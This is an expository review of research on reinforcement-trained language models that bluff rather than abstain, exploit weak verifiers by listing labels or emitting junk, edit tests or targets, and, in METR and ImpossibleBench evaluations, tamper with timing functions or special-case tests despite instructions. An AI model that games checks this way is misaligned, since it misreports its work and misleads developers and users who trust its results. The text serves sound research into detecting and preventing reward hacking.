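Instructions may explain some of the differences between studies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told models to make no additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. With these instructions, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, abstained on 82% of a sample of UMWP problems, a higher rate than the leaderboard gives for GPT-5.2. It abstained on only 54% of unanswerable problems adapted mostly from competitions, where missing information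 is harder to notice.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't notice the missing premise, a failure of receptivity, or because it notices and answers anyway, a failure of reactivity. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the gap early but kept writing. When they asked R1 for the value of *a* and told it nothing else, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

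Gu and colleagues measured the two failures separately by having a language model judge from each trace whether the tested model had recognised that information was missing. They trained two open models with GRPO on data that included missing-premise problems. Afterwards, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the gap in 77.8% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 63.6%. The distilled 14B model detected it in 64.7% and abstained on 52.7%. If the models abstained only when they had detected a gap, each still answered about 18% of the questions in which it detected one.

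These figures depend on what counts as detection. A model that writes "maybe the problem lacks information" may be expressing one of many passing doubts, some of them about answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found more uncertainty in the traces than in the final answers. But counting that uncertainty as abstention also produced more false alarms on answerable questions, particularly for a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length.

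Liu and colleagues looked for evidence that didn't depend on such remarks. They interrupted models partway through failed responses and asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the models often explained it correctly. This is fairly weak evidence that the models had already recognized the problem, because the request reveals that the question has no answer. Liu and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. By the end of the trace, most probes were more than 80% accurate. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable, but this doesn't show that the models could use it to decide whether to answer.

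Gu and colleagues also trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. They rewarded the models when the final response agreed with this judgement. The models then abstained almost every time they detected a gap, which suggests that training can correct this failure of reactivity if it rewards models for acting on their judgement.

### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

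The studies so far show that rewards can discourage abstention, but not how large a reward must be to change a model's behaviour. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives a rule that predicts the required size from measurements made before training.

The clearest example is a model that reviews short programs. One program should calculate the nth term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d, but a buggy version uses a + (n − 2)d. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the buggy version returns 7 instead of 9, so these inputs prove that it is wrong. A model that answers "buggy" can support its verdict with a counterexample like this, which another program can check. It can't support the verdict "correct" in the same way, because passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

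A model gets a reward of b for answering that a program is "correct", whether or not it is. It gets r for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample and nothing for answering "buggy" without one. If the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a counterexample is an attempt that earns r with probability p, the rate at which the checker accepts the model's attempts before training.

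Suppose n responses to a buggy program include k bluffs and n − k attempts. The expected mean reward is

μ = [kb + (n − k)pr] / n

Bottman and Oblomkov subtract this mean from each reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the expected advantages are

- bluff: b − μ = (n − k)(b − pr)/n
- attempt: pr − μ = k(pr − b)/n

Whenever a group contains both attempts and non-attempts, one kind has a positive advantage and the other has a negative one. Attempts have the positive advantage if pr is greater than b. Honesty here is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, and the baseline rule is that it persists when pr/b is greater than 1.

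Suppose the model's attempts succeed with probability p = 0.66. If the reward for a successful attempt, r, equals the reward for a bluff, b, then an attempt earns 0.66b on average and a bluff earns b, so training favours the bluff. Attempts earn more on average only if r exceeds b/0.66, or about 1.52b.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. The model received some facts and rules and had to decide whether a goal followed from them. If it answered that the goal didn't follow, it had to list everything that did, and a program checked the list. The researchers gave a reward of b for an unproved claim that the goal followed, to make this claim analogous to "correct" for programs.

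A model with 3 billion parameters had a p of 0.66 on the harder puzzles. When pr/b was 0.50 or 0.80, its honesty fell to zero within 60 steps. When the ratio was 1.07, two runs ended with honesty at 71% and 77%. Across seven conditions covering puzzles, programs and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which the researchers define as honesty of 20% or less.

### The race between bluffs and better attempts

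Some runs survived with a ratio slightly below 1 because the model's attempts can improve during training, whereas the baseline rule treats p as fixed. If enough attempts remain while the success rate rises, attempts can start to get more reward on average than bluffs. If the model stops making attempts before then, it cannot recover.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave an honest verdict a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was the same for both at the start, but only the checker's rose as the attempts improved.

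On the easier puzzles, where p was 0.77, each version was run four times with pr/b at 0.95. The success rate had to pass about 81% for attempts to earn more reward than bluffs. In the checker runs, honesty fell to lows of 6% to 48%, then recovered to 68% to 85% as the success rate rose to about 87%. In all four lottery runs, honesty collapsed to 1% or less. With pr/b at 0.93, honesty survived in one of two checker runs.

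Runs recovered less on the harder puzzles. At a ratio of 0.92, three checked runs fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%, while three lottery runs ended at almost zero.

In the runs at 0.95 under the checker, valid attempts became 12 percentage points more common than before training, and only about one point of that increase came from the model choosing easier puzzles. A checked reward can therefore make a model better at finding the evidence for a verdict, provided the model doesn't stop searching first.

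This suggests rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing that reward once the model has improved. The model for the harder puzzles first went through a phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. It then ended 78% to 82% honest in three runs, under the same rewards that had left the original model 20% to 47% honest.

### The pull of correct programs

The baseline rule also ignores the programs that really are correct. Rewarding "correct" on those makes the model more likely to give the same verdict on buggy programs. With this pull included, an update raises honesty when

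p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s(W_o c)/(W_t b)

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how undecided the model is about the buggy programs, and W_o measures the same for the correct ones. On a correct program, the right verdict earns c more reward than the wrong one, and s measures how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the verdict on the other. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs, W_o shrinks and so does κ, leaving a rule close to the baseline.

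A run slightly above the baseline threshold should therefore get worse before it gets better, and this happened with both code models. With pr/b at 1.25, a 3B Qwen model labeled 66% of buggy programs as buggy at the start, none by step 30, and 39% by step 100.

The results for the two code models also show the harm of paying too much for "buggy":

| Model and pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
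|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, before training | 66% | 80% |
| Ratio 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Ratio 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| Ratio 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Ratio 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 65% | 74% |
| Ratio 0.95 | 3% | 100% |
| Ratio 1.25 | 49% | 94% |
| Ratio 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Ratio 3 | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called only about half of the correct programs correct. If one counts only the buggy programs, both models look very honest, but a model that called every program buggy would look even more honest. In one run, the researchers trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs, and it was calling every program buggy within 30 steps.

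The test had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so averaging the two columns gives overall accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Phi's was 69.5%, 72% and 69.5%. The ratio changed how often the models gave each verdict far more than how well they distinguished buggy programs from correct ones. These figures come from one run per ratio, so the small gains at a ratio of 2 may be due to chance.

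### Overpaying for "I don't know"

An answer to a mathematics problem can be checked, but "I don't know" is rewarded without a check. If the reward for abstaining is too large, a model can stop trying to solve the problems.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K with a 1.5B model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so this scheme is equivalent to a reward of b = λ for abstaining and r = 1 + λ for a correct answer. The baseline rule predicts that the model will keep answering while λ is below p/(1 − p), about 2.34 here.

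The model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems when the penalty was a quarter of the predicted threshold, and on at least 99% when it was four times the threshold. At the higher penalty, it abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty 1.25 times the threshold did not stop the model from answering, because its accuracy improved soon enough.

An ordinary outcome reward sets λ to zero, so the rule always favours answering. This fits the loss of abstention that Song and colleagues measured.

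A model that weighed each problem separately would abstain only when its chance of success was too low. The model showed some sign of this at the intermediate penalty, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had found harder before training and 1% of the rest. At the highest penalty, difficulty made almost no difference to how often it abstained. The experiment tests whether a model responds to its own chance of error. It doesn't test whether a model notices a missing premise, because all of these problems had answers.

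### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that has learned to bluff may no longer be able to distinguish the cases, or it may still distinguish them but give the same verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the easier logic puzzles. Before the reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to the model's activity just before it answered, and the probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether the goal followed. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

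Given a random puzzle whose goal follows and a random one whose goal doesn't, the probe still scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Yet these models claimed on nearly every puzzle that the goal followed.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without reactivity. The distinction that should determine the verdict is still there, just as Matilda still knows she ought to stop waltzing, but the verdict no longer depends on it. Reusing the old probe makes the evidence stronger, because a new one could have been fitted to some other trace of the answer. The researchers had also made the puzzles in matched pairs with the same facts and number of rules, so the probe couldn't rely on simple differences in length.

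However, the collapse changed the model's internal activity. Puzzles whose goals didn't follow now got probe scores closer to those of puzzles whose goals did, so the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them at its original cutoff. A probe also shows only that the information is present. To confirm that the model had recognised the truth and overridden it, researchers would need to intervene, for example by altering the activity the probe reads and checking whether the verdict changes.

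All of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most a few hundred steps, and many of the results near the threshold come from one or two runs. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. The researchers calculate that this would move the threshold for the easier puzzles to about r = b, but they didn't train a model that way.

The researchers also designed the rewards to tempt the models. They had hidden tests that could have exposed every buggy program in the set, but chose not to run those tests when the model answered "correct". As with the answer key that keeps rewarding 36 for the hall, a collapse in honesty is better evidence about the reward than about what the model had learned earlier. On the puzzles, rewarding only valid proofs and lists kept honesty between 90% and 99.5%. The same fix isn't available for ordinary code review, because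 passing a set of tests doesn't prove a program correct, and a reward for answering "correct" will also reward that answer on buggy programs that the tests miss.

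## Training against verifiers that accept wrong work

When a verifier accepts wrong work, training reinforces that work as strongly as correct work. Researchers can see what a model learns from this by training it once with a weak verifier and once with a stricter one, keeping everything else the same. Two such experiments from 2026 seem to have conflicting results. In one, a model trained with a weak verifier learned to copy out the labels in a puzzle when it should have been looking for a rule. In the other, using a weak set of tests instead of a stricter one made almost no difference to what the model could do afterwards.

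### Rules and lists

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels. The paper's example has two trains:

| Train | Its car | Label |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0, red | eastbound |
| train1 | car1, blue | westbound |

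Models answer in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A suitable rule here would be

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

which means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. But a model could also just repeat the labels:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

Suppose a model is asked for a rule that labels two trains. A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train the right label will accept either a general rule or a list of the two labels. The list is a false positive because it can't be used to label a third train.

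Helff and colleagues tell the two apart by renaming every train and car but leaving the colours alone. In the example, train0 and its car become t1 and c1, and train1 and its car become t2 and c2. The rule still makes t1 eastbound, because c1 is red. The list fails, because it covers only train0 and train1, which are no longer in the puzzle. They call this *isomorphic perturbation testing*, since the renamed puzzle has the same logical structure as the original.

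The model answers only the original puzzle, and a program checks that answer against both the original and the renamed version. A failure therefore can't be due to the renamed version being harder, which was a constant concern with altered competition problems.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose a model describes each eastbound train by its cars, so that a train is eastbound if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or two green ones, and so on through the whole set. This is still a list, but it would pass the test because the renaming doesn't change the names of colours and lengths, and only testing it on new trains would reveal the problem.

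### Which models made lists

The test had 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows results for some of the models. The last column gives the share of the 250 hardest puzzles where each model found a rule that still worked after the renaming.

| Model | Lists on the 500 easier puzzles | Lists on the 500 harder puzzles | Rules found, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
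| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7% |

Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 lists on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 mini made 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of these totals differ by one from the detailed results in the table. None of the GPT-4 or Ministral models made any. The researchers conclude that listing is specific to models trained by RLVR, and that it becomes more common with harder puzzles and longer thinking.

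Nearly three-quarters of the lists came from GPT-5 nano, so the totals mostly reflect one small model. The groups also differ in many ways besides whether their training used verifiable rewards. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, and the paper marks its classification of them as presumed.

The Olmo models are better documented. Olmo 3 32B went through RLVR and made no lists, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, made 13. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one pair of models. Olmo 3.1 also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles (81%, compared with 99% for Olmo 3), so the extra training changed more than how often the model made lists.

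Later results from the same research group make the general claim look too strong. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* adds two more OpenAI models that made many lists, o3-mini (140) and GPT-OSS 120B (57 at medium effort). But it records none for GPT-5.4 Mini, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash found real rules almost as often as GPT-5. At least one of these four models was probably trained on verifiable rewards. More effort also doesn't always produce more lists. GPT-5 nano made 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and GPT-OSS 120B made 4, 57 and 11 at the same levels.

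Whether a list is a fair answer depends partly on how the puzzle is worded. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark that supplied the puzzles, includes an example of the instructions. The model must write a Prolog rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body" that is true of every eastbound train and false of every westbound one, and it should aim for the shortest correct rule. A bare list of trains doesn't have that form, so a model that writes one is ignoring an explicit instruction. But the instructions don't mention trains outside the puzzle, so the model has to infer that its rule should apply to new ones.

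Some lists did have the required form. GPT-5 answered one puzzle with a rule that makes a train eastbound if it has any car on a list running from car0_1 to car10_1. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues worry that training may have encouraged the model to conceal what it was doing. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for a rule in that form. If the model had looked for a pattern and found none, this may have been the shortest correct rule it had.

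Failing to find a pattern can't fully explain the lists, though. GPT-4o failed almost all of the harder puzzles and GPT-5 mini at low effort failed most of them, but neither made a list. Both nearly always gave valid Prolog, so most of their failures were rules that got some labels wrong. A wrong rule is no more useful than a list, but a weak verifier would reward only the list.

### The same model with two verifiers

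Comparing finished models can't show where the habit came from, so Helff and colleagues also did two training runs, both starting from the same version of Olmo 3 7B. That version had already been trained on examples and on preferences between responses. Both runs used the benchmark's puzzles and the standard Olmo training recipe, and each lasted about 500 steps. One run rewarded any answer that gave the right labels, while the other rewarded only answers that still worked after the renaming.

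In the run with the weak verifier, the weak and strict verifiers' scores stayed close for about 250 steps. After that, the weak verifier's score kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. If every accepted answer earned the full 10 points, that gap means about 35% of the model's answers were lists by then. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

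This is much better evidence than the comparison of finished models, because only the verifier differed. But the paper reports just one run per verifier, with one 7B model and one kind of puzzle. We don't know how reliably the gap would appear if someone repeated the experiment.

The strict score levelled off but did not collapse, which suggests that the model mostly used lists for puzzles it couldn't solve and kept finding rules for many of the others. This fits the earlier arithmetic for shortcuts, since a list that always passes has its greatest advantage where real rules seldom succeed. If this is right, the weak verifier left the model able to find patterns but removed the incentive to extend that ability to harder puzzles.

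### A leaky test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment on ordinary programming tasks, with a verifier whose weaknesses nobody had planted. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A wrong program can pass all of a problem's tests if they happen to miss its mistake. A later project, MBPP+, had generated about 105 more tests per problem.

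The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these tasks for 400 steps. In one condition, a program earned reward by passing the original, leaky tests, and in the other by passing the additional tests instead. Each condition had five runs. The study was *preregistered*, meaning that the main analyses and the criteria for judging them were fixed before the results existed.

On 292 new tasks, scored with the additional tests, the models trained on those tests were 0.20 percentage points more accurate than the models trained on the leaky tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). This easily met the preregistered criterion that the leaky tests should lower accuracy by less than 1.5 points. But both conditions raised accuracy on the new MBPP tasks by less than three points, so there was little improvement for the leaky tests to reduce.

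The leaky tests did reward wrong code. About 15% of the programs that earned reward failed the additional tests, and an audit of all 2,821 that failed classified 47.57% as truly wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The estimate was 69% under the audit's original rules, so it depends considerably on how wrong code is defined.

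If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives should have become more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The model also didn't settle on a single exploit. For the task with the most persistent errors, the audit found 55 truly wrong programs, all different.

The same errors were present before training. The study sampled programs from its three starting models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did (7 of 11 when pooled across models). The study interprets this as selection of errors that the models already made and the leaky tests failed to catch, rather than learned exploitation.

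This kind of selection could still do harm, because GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the leaky tests, every passing program failed the additional ones, so all the reinforcement went to false positives. The models trained on the additional tests also led by 1.6 points on the 47 new tasks whose original tests were known to be leaky, a possible sign of harm from the leaky tests. But this could easily be chance, since one of the other two model families showed the opposite pattern.

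The models from both of those families, which also have about a billion parameters, produced many false positives that were truly wrong too (45% and 63% of the total). The study trained them for 800 steps in new runs and again found no growth. For the Llama model this is weak evidence, because the test would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

### Why both results can hold

A list works on every train puzzle, so if a model earns reward for making one, the update can make lists more likely on other puzzles too. Scattered bugs that each slip past three tests give training no single behaviour to reinforce across tasks. For example, forgetting to handle an empty input might go unnoticed in one function, but the same mistake will often fail the tests for the next.

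This is a conjecture, because neither experiment compared the two kinds of weakness in the same model. In the closest test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate verifier, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. When the verifier made random mistakes, the model learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate, much as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts.

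Verifier errors that followed a pattern had other effects. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word. Its arithmetic was still mostly correct, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code that it couldn't run and then giving an arbitrary number as its answer, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

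To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a pattern's *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y)

where Sₜ is the set of responses containing the pattern t, the sum covers every response y in that set, and A*(y) is the advantage that y would have under an accurate verifier. C(t) is positive if responses with the pattern tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. Rewarding a common pattern with a negative value led to collapse, while rewarding a common pattern with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value tended to die out before they could spread.

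The coding results fit this account fairly well, because each bug is rare and is associated with wrong answers. Lists fit it less well, because they always fail a strict verifier and were presumably rare at the start, yet they didn't die out as the bugs did. The difficulty of the puzzles may explain this. If the model finds no real rule for a puzzle in any of its attempts, an accurate verifier would fail every response and every A* would be zero. Nothing would then favour rules over lists, and the weak verifier would reinforce only the lists.

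The length of training could also matter. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model, trained as a verifier, helped decide whether mathematics answers were correct. It judged a fixed set of answers better than its untrained version did. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the model producing the answers began to get them accepted by writing a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. A run that ended at 400 steps would not have revealed the problem. The model's rewards rose sharply while its real accuracy fell.

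This exploit was also general, because a "{" can work on any question. The same collapse did not occur with the untrained verifier, an ordinary rule-based one, or one that gave its verdict without writing any reasoning first. In the train experiment, though, the gap opened after about 250 steps, so 400 steps can be long enough for a model to learn an exploit. The number of steps is also only a rough measure, because the amount of data per step can vary widely.

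Model size is a less convincing explanation. The coding models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the train model had 7 billion, so the smaller models may have been less able to find exploits. But Egashira and colleagues saw plateaus and collapse in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano made far more lists than GPT-5. The generality of the exploit seems to fit all of these results better, but the two main experiments also differ in subject and difficulty, and no one has varied these factors one at a time.

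### Exploits that a model already knows

Training can reward an exploit only if the model tries it at least once. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier training affects whether a model does so. In their task, the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and the test is in another. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by changing the target or by making the test always pass.

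They first trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed the target to match a sum it could produce. The other six got better at the real task, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then took the models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated unprompted. After this supervised training, the models still hardly ever cheated. But after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers. When the researchers removed the cheating examples beforehand, the same model's cheating stayed near zero and it truly solved about 78% of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B didn't start cheating even when its training included the cheating examples.

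Selection and learned exploitation are hard to separate here. The model got the idea from its examples, but reward turned a very rare behaviour into the usual one. The behaviour also displaced real solutions, which is worse than what happened with the trains, where the strict score only levelled off.

The cheating spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests after supervised training, and in 17% after reinforcement learning. It cheated differently there, by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into the program. A language model, GPT-5 nano, identified these cases, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

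*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task and found that a model trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learned to exploit the test. It then added a reward for responses that resembled a set of demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. The model trained with this added reward hardly cheated, and it solved nearly as many problems as one trained on the true reward.

Exploits can also be hard to produce on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of planted loophole. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for them. Some of the apparent cheating turned out to be genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed, as in the leaky-suite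 experiment.

EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 of the loopholes and tested them on the other 13. When the instructions didn't mention loopholes, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. When the instructions asked for them, both found about 35%. So the models were about equally able to find the new loopholes but differed in how often they used them without being asked. This difference could explain why a similar verifier produces cheating in one family of models and not in another.

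### Finding the gaps before training

Developers can look for a verifier's weaknesses before training a model against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts *fuzzing*, which tests software with large numbers of awkward inputs. Its program generates answers with known faults, such as a response that contains the right number but gives a different final answer, and runs them through a weak verifier and a stricter one. Answers that only the weak verifier accepts show what needs fixing.

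Ray's deliberately buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong requests to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none. These rates depend on which faults the program generates, so they don't measure how often real verifiers fail. Ray also used simple search procedures instead of a language model, so the results show that the gaps are easy to find, but not that a model would learn to use them.

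A strict verifier can reject correct work, which also has odd effects. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Both models still learned to do the sums, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the Olmo model learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector didn't recognize as English.

For programming tasks, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a check that doesn't require inventing faults. Before training, the check samples 16 programs per task from the starting model and runs them on both sets of tests. Tasks where many programs passed only the original tests tended to produce false positives later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The check can find only errors the model already makes, so it would probably miss an exploit that first appears after hundreds of training steps.

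### What follows if the verifier decides

In the train experiment, the same model and training method led to rules with the strict verifier and many lists with the weak one. The model could earn full reward from the weak verifier without considering the colour or length of any car, but had to use those features to pass the strict one. Rewarding accepted answers therefore doesn't alone make a model respond to the reasons behind them. Training seems to favour the relevant reasons when the model can't find an easier way to pass.

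Training can work with an imperfect verifier. The leaky tests let through a good deal of wrong code, and most of the models in *Countdown-Code* improved at the real task despite an obvious loophole. It matters more whether the verifier's gaps let one behaviour succeed on many problems, and whether the model is likely to try that behaviour. The verifier's overall error rate doesn't measure either. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers to begin with.

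It is less clear whether the model trained with the strict verifier learned a general habit of looking for rules or only that lists earn no reward, because every reward it received fits both explanations. Someone could test this by giving the model new puzzles with a weak verifier and seeing what it does at first. If it kept looking for rules even on puzzles it found hard, that would suggest training had made it more responsive to reasons. If it soon switched to lists, it was probably tracking what the verifier accepts.

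None of these experiments included that test. But Khalifa and colleagues showed that a habit of cheating can carry over to new tasks, so a habit of looking for rules might as well. Supervised training provides some evidence for this. In *SLR*, Helff and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct rules for the train puzzles, and its accuracy on similar puzzles about houses rose from 10.3% to 42.3%. But that model learned by imitating rules that someone had already found, so we can't tell from this result whether rewarding a model for finding rules would have the same effect.

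## Released models when the score and the task diverge

Evaluators have tested released models on tasks where cheating scores higher than honest work. This puts them in the position of Kant's shopkeeper when fair prices stop being good for business. These models are far more capable than most models in the experiments with weak verifiers, but their developers say little about their training.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

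In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which described unusually high rates of cheating on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, OpenAI's o3 in particular often exploited the test environment instead of doing the intended work. The task most open to this was speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) mention models that tampered with the function that measures time, so that the scoring program rated their code as faster than it was.

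Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints METR's results for different instructions:

| Request added to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

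The percentages are consistent with 20 attempts per request. If so, the drop from 80% to 70% is only two attempts, and none of the differences means much. But asking for honest work clearly did not produce it. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate test of five OpenAI and Anthropic models, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

METR used the models' written reasoning to detect and catalogue the cheating. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. If that is right, the models were like Matilda at the waltz, receptive to a reason against cheating but not reactive to it.

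### What a model's disapproval shows

A model might also call cheating wrong only because it has learned from human writing that people do. It can then correctly answer that a user would object, even if that objection had no effect on its actions. A question about past conduct is also a new input, so it may lead the model to consider something it did not consider when it acted.

Remarks that a model writes before it acts are better evidence. Rogero quotes traces from OpenAI's training in which models describe their plan as a "fudge" or a "hack" and then decide to go ahead. These remarks are still ambiguous, because programmers also call a quick but legitimate fix a hack. The probe experiment on bluffing models went further by examining internal activity, but outsiders usually can't do this with commercial models.

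The model may also take the score to be the real task. If passing the verifier was all that mattered in training, a model might treat the test as the best guide to what the user wants and the written instructions as a rough description of it. It would then be mistaken about which reasons count, which is closer to a failure of receptivity. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and Thaman suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. But a request not to cheat should correct such a misunderstanding, and in METR's experiment these requests made little difference.

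Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards, then tested it where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and did so more as its original training progressed. This is some of the best evidence that training taught a released model to follow what the grader accepts, because it compares stages of the same model. The experiment can't show whether o3 took what the grader rewards to be what people really wanted or followed it regardless.

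### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues built programming tasks that no model can pass without violating the instructions. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and had a language model alter the tests so they contradicted the written specification. In one problem the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. This is much like the hall whose answer key gives 36, except the model can see the key.

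In the *one-off* version of each task, one expected value is wrong. The *conflicting* version includes both the correct test and one that contradicts it, so no program can legitimately pass both. The instructions in the main experiment told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model that followed them would score 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are self-contained problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

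Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The cheating rate counts only passes, so it doesn't distinguish a model that tries to cheat and fails from one that refuses. This may be why models cheated more often on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Some of the difference between strong and weak models could therefore come from skill.

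Cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers asked only for code that met the specification and told the models not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest instructions, which told them to stop if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. GPT-5 could evidently detect the contradiction and act on it. It was therefore reactive all along under Fischer and Ravizza's single-case standard, much as Fred the agoraphobe is because he would leave a burning house. It rates lower on a graded standard because it needed to be told exactly what to do.

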